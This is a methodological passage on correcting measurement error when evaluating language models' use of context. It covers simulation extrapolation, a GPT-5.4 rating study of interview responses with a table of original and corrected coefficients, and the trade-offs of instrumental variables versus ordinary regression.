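
The size of the checked sample also matters in tests of context use. Based on 115 human labels from Joren and colleagues' study of sufficient context, a string-matching check would shrink an accuracy gap to an estimated 62 per cent of its true size. With so few labels, that figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 76 per cent. A measured gap of 47 points would then correspond to a true gap of between 62 and 98 points, before allowing for error in the measured gap itself.

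Error rates estimated from the checked cases must also hold for the unchecked ones. If software mislabels passages about famous subjects more often, and the tested model is also more accurate on those subjects, the researcher needs separate error rates for famous and obscure subjects. Human labels also contain mistakes, and treating them as perfect leaves some of the bias uncorrected.

Ludwig and colleagues ask researchers to define the measurement they would make if time and money were unlimited. A lawyer can read a statute and decide whether it answers a question. It's much harder to define the correct value for how far a passage should move a particular model's log-odds, since that depends on what information the model already has. Hand-checking is therefore better suited to labels such as "sufficient" than to numerical ratings of evidence strength.

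### Simulation extrapolation

In another method, simulation extrapolation, the researcher adds extra random noise to the proxy, refits the regression, and measures how much the slope falls. After repeating this with several amounts of noise, the researcher extends the trend backwards to estimate the slope with no noise in the proxy.

In the worked example, the proxy's noise variance of 2 gives a slope of 0.6. Adding noise with a variance of 2 lowers the slope to 3/7, or 0.43, and adding noise with a variance of 4 instead lowers it to 3/9, or 0.33. A curve with the same form as the attenuation formula passes through these three points and reaches 1 at zero noise. A quadratic curve through the same points reaches only 0.85, so a poorly chosen curve can leave a sizeable part of the bias uncorrected.

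The researcher must also know the proxy's original noise variance. If they think it is 1 when it is 2, they will stop the extrapolation too early and get 0.75 even with the right curve.

Ivey and colleagues applied this method to 16,940 interview responses from 14 research projects. GPT-5.4 rated each response on several characteristics and on how likely it was to have contributed to the published findings. Clarity didn't predict contribution, and the researchers wanted to know whether noisy ratings could be why. They set the amount of noise based on how closely GPT-5.4 agreed with human raters on 100 responses.

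| Characteristic of the response | Original coefficient | Corrected coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the research question | 0.922 | 1.320 |
| Shows personal significance | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Gives specific details | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Goes beyond the question asked | 0.093 | 0.002 |
| Relevance to the question asked | 0.081 | 0.040 |
| Clarity | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Clarity still had almost no relationship with contribution, so random noise of the assumed size doesn't explain the original result. The correction raised the largest coefficient by 43 per cent and reduced several others. The coefficient for going beyond the question, which had been statistically significant, fell almost to zero. The two-predictor formula implies this pattern if some of the smaller coefficients had partly reflected relevance to the research question.

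The assumed noise may be too small because Ivey and colleagues chose the 100 responses so that high and low ratings were equally common. This probably gave the sample more true variation than the full dataset and made the ratings look more reliable. The method also can't remove errors shared by the predictors and the outcome. GPT-5.4 rated both, so if it underrates short replies on both relevance and contribution, the coefficient of 1.320 is partly an artefact.

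### When ordinary regression does better

Instrumental variables remove bias but widen the intervals. The table shows the expected results for the worked example with 100 pieces of evidence, if the other influences on the answer have a variance of 1.

| Method | Expected slope | Approximate 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the true strength | 1.0 | 0.89 to 1.11 |
| Regression on one rating | 0.6 | 0.47 to 0.73 |
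| Regression on the average of two ratings | 0.75 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| One rating as an instrument for the other | 1.0 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| Both directions combined | 1.0 | 0.78 to 1.22 |

Perez, Hollard and Vranceanu (2021), in *How Serious is the Measurement-Error Problem in Risk-Aversion Tasks?*, analyzed 16 datasets in which people repeated a risk task within one session. About half the variance in the measures was noise. In simulations based on these data, the stacked method of Gillen and colleagues removed almost all the attenuation, but real effects could still appear statistically insignificant in small samples. Increasing the sample to 500 people largely solved this problem.

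An instrument therefore gives little help to a researcher who only wants to know whether a model ignores the evidence. In the earlier test with 20 items and a true slope of 0.3, the ordinary slope is typically 1.7 standard errors from zero. The instrumental-variable estimate is larger, but so is its standard error, and the estimate is typically still 1.7 standard errors from zero. Averaging the two ratings gives an estimate that is still too low but typically 1.9 standard errors from zero, which makes a real response easier to detect.

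Ordinary regression can also come closer to the true slope than an instrumental-variable estimate when the proxy is reliable and the test has few items. If the proxy has a reliability of 0.9, the ordinary slope is only 10 per cent too low. With answers as noisy as those in the earlier table, where V had a variance of 4, the extra uncertainty of the instrumental-variable estimate outweighs that bias on tests with fewer than roughly 40 items.

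A weak instrument, one that barely tracks the proxy, gives much worse estimates. If the second rating had a reliability of 0.1, the interval for the slope would run from about 0.4 to 1.6 with 100 items. With 20 items, the two ratings would have a negative covariance in about one sample in seven, and in those samples the estimate would usually have the wrong sign. When the covariance is close to zero, the estimate can be very large, for the same reason that disattenuation fails when an estimated reliability is close to zero. Economists often treat an instrument as weak if the first-stage F statistic, which measures how well the instrument predicts the proxy, is below 10. In this example it would be about 6 with 100 items.

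More data doesn't remove the bias from an instrument whose errors are correlated with other influences on the answer. Suppose the tested model itself supplies the second rating, and whatever makes it overrate a document also shifts its answer in the same direction. If the rating error has a covariance of 2 with the other influences on the answer, the instrumental-variables estimate tends to (3 + 2)/3, or about 1.67, as the sample grows. The ordinary slope of 0.6, estimated from a first rating without this fault, would be closer to the true value of 1.
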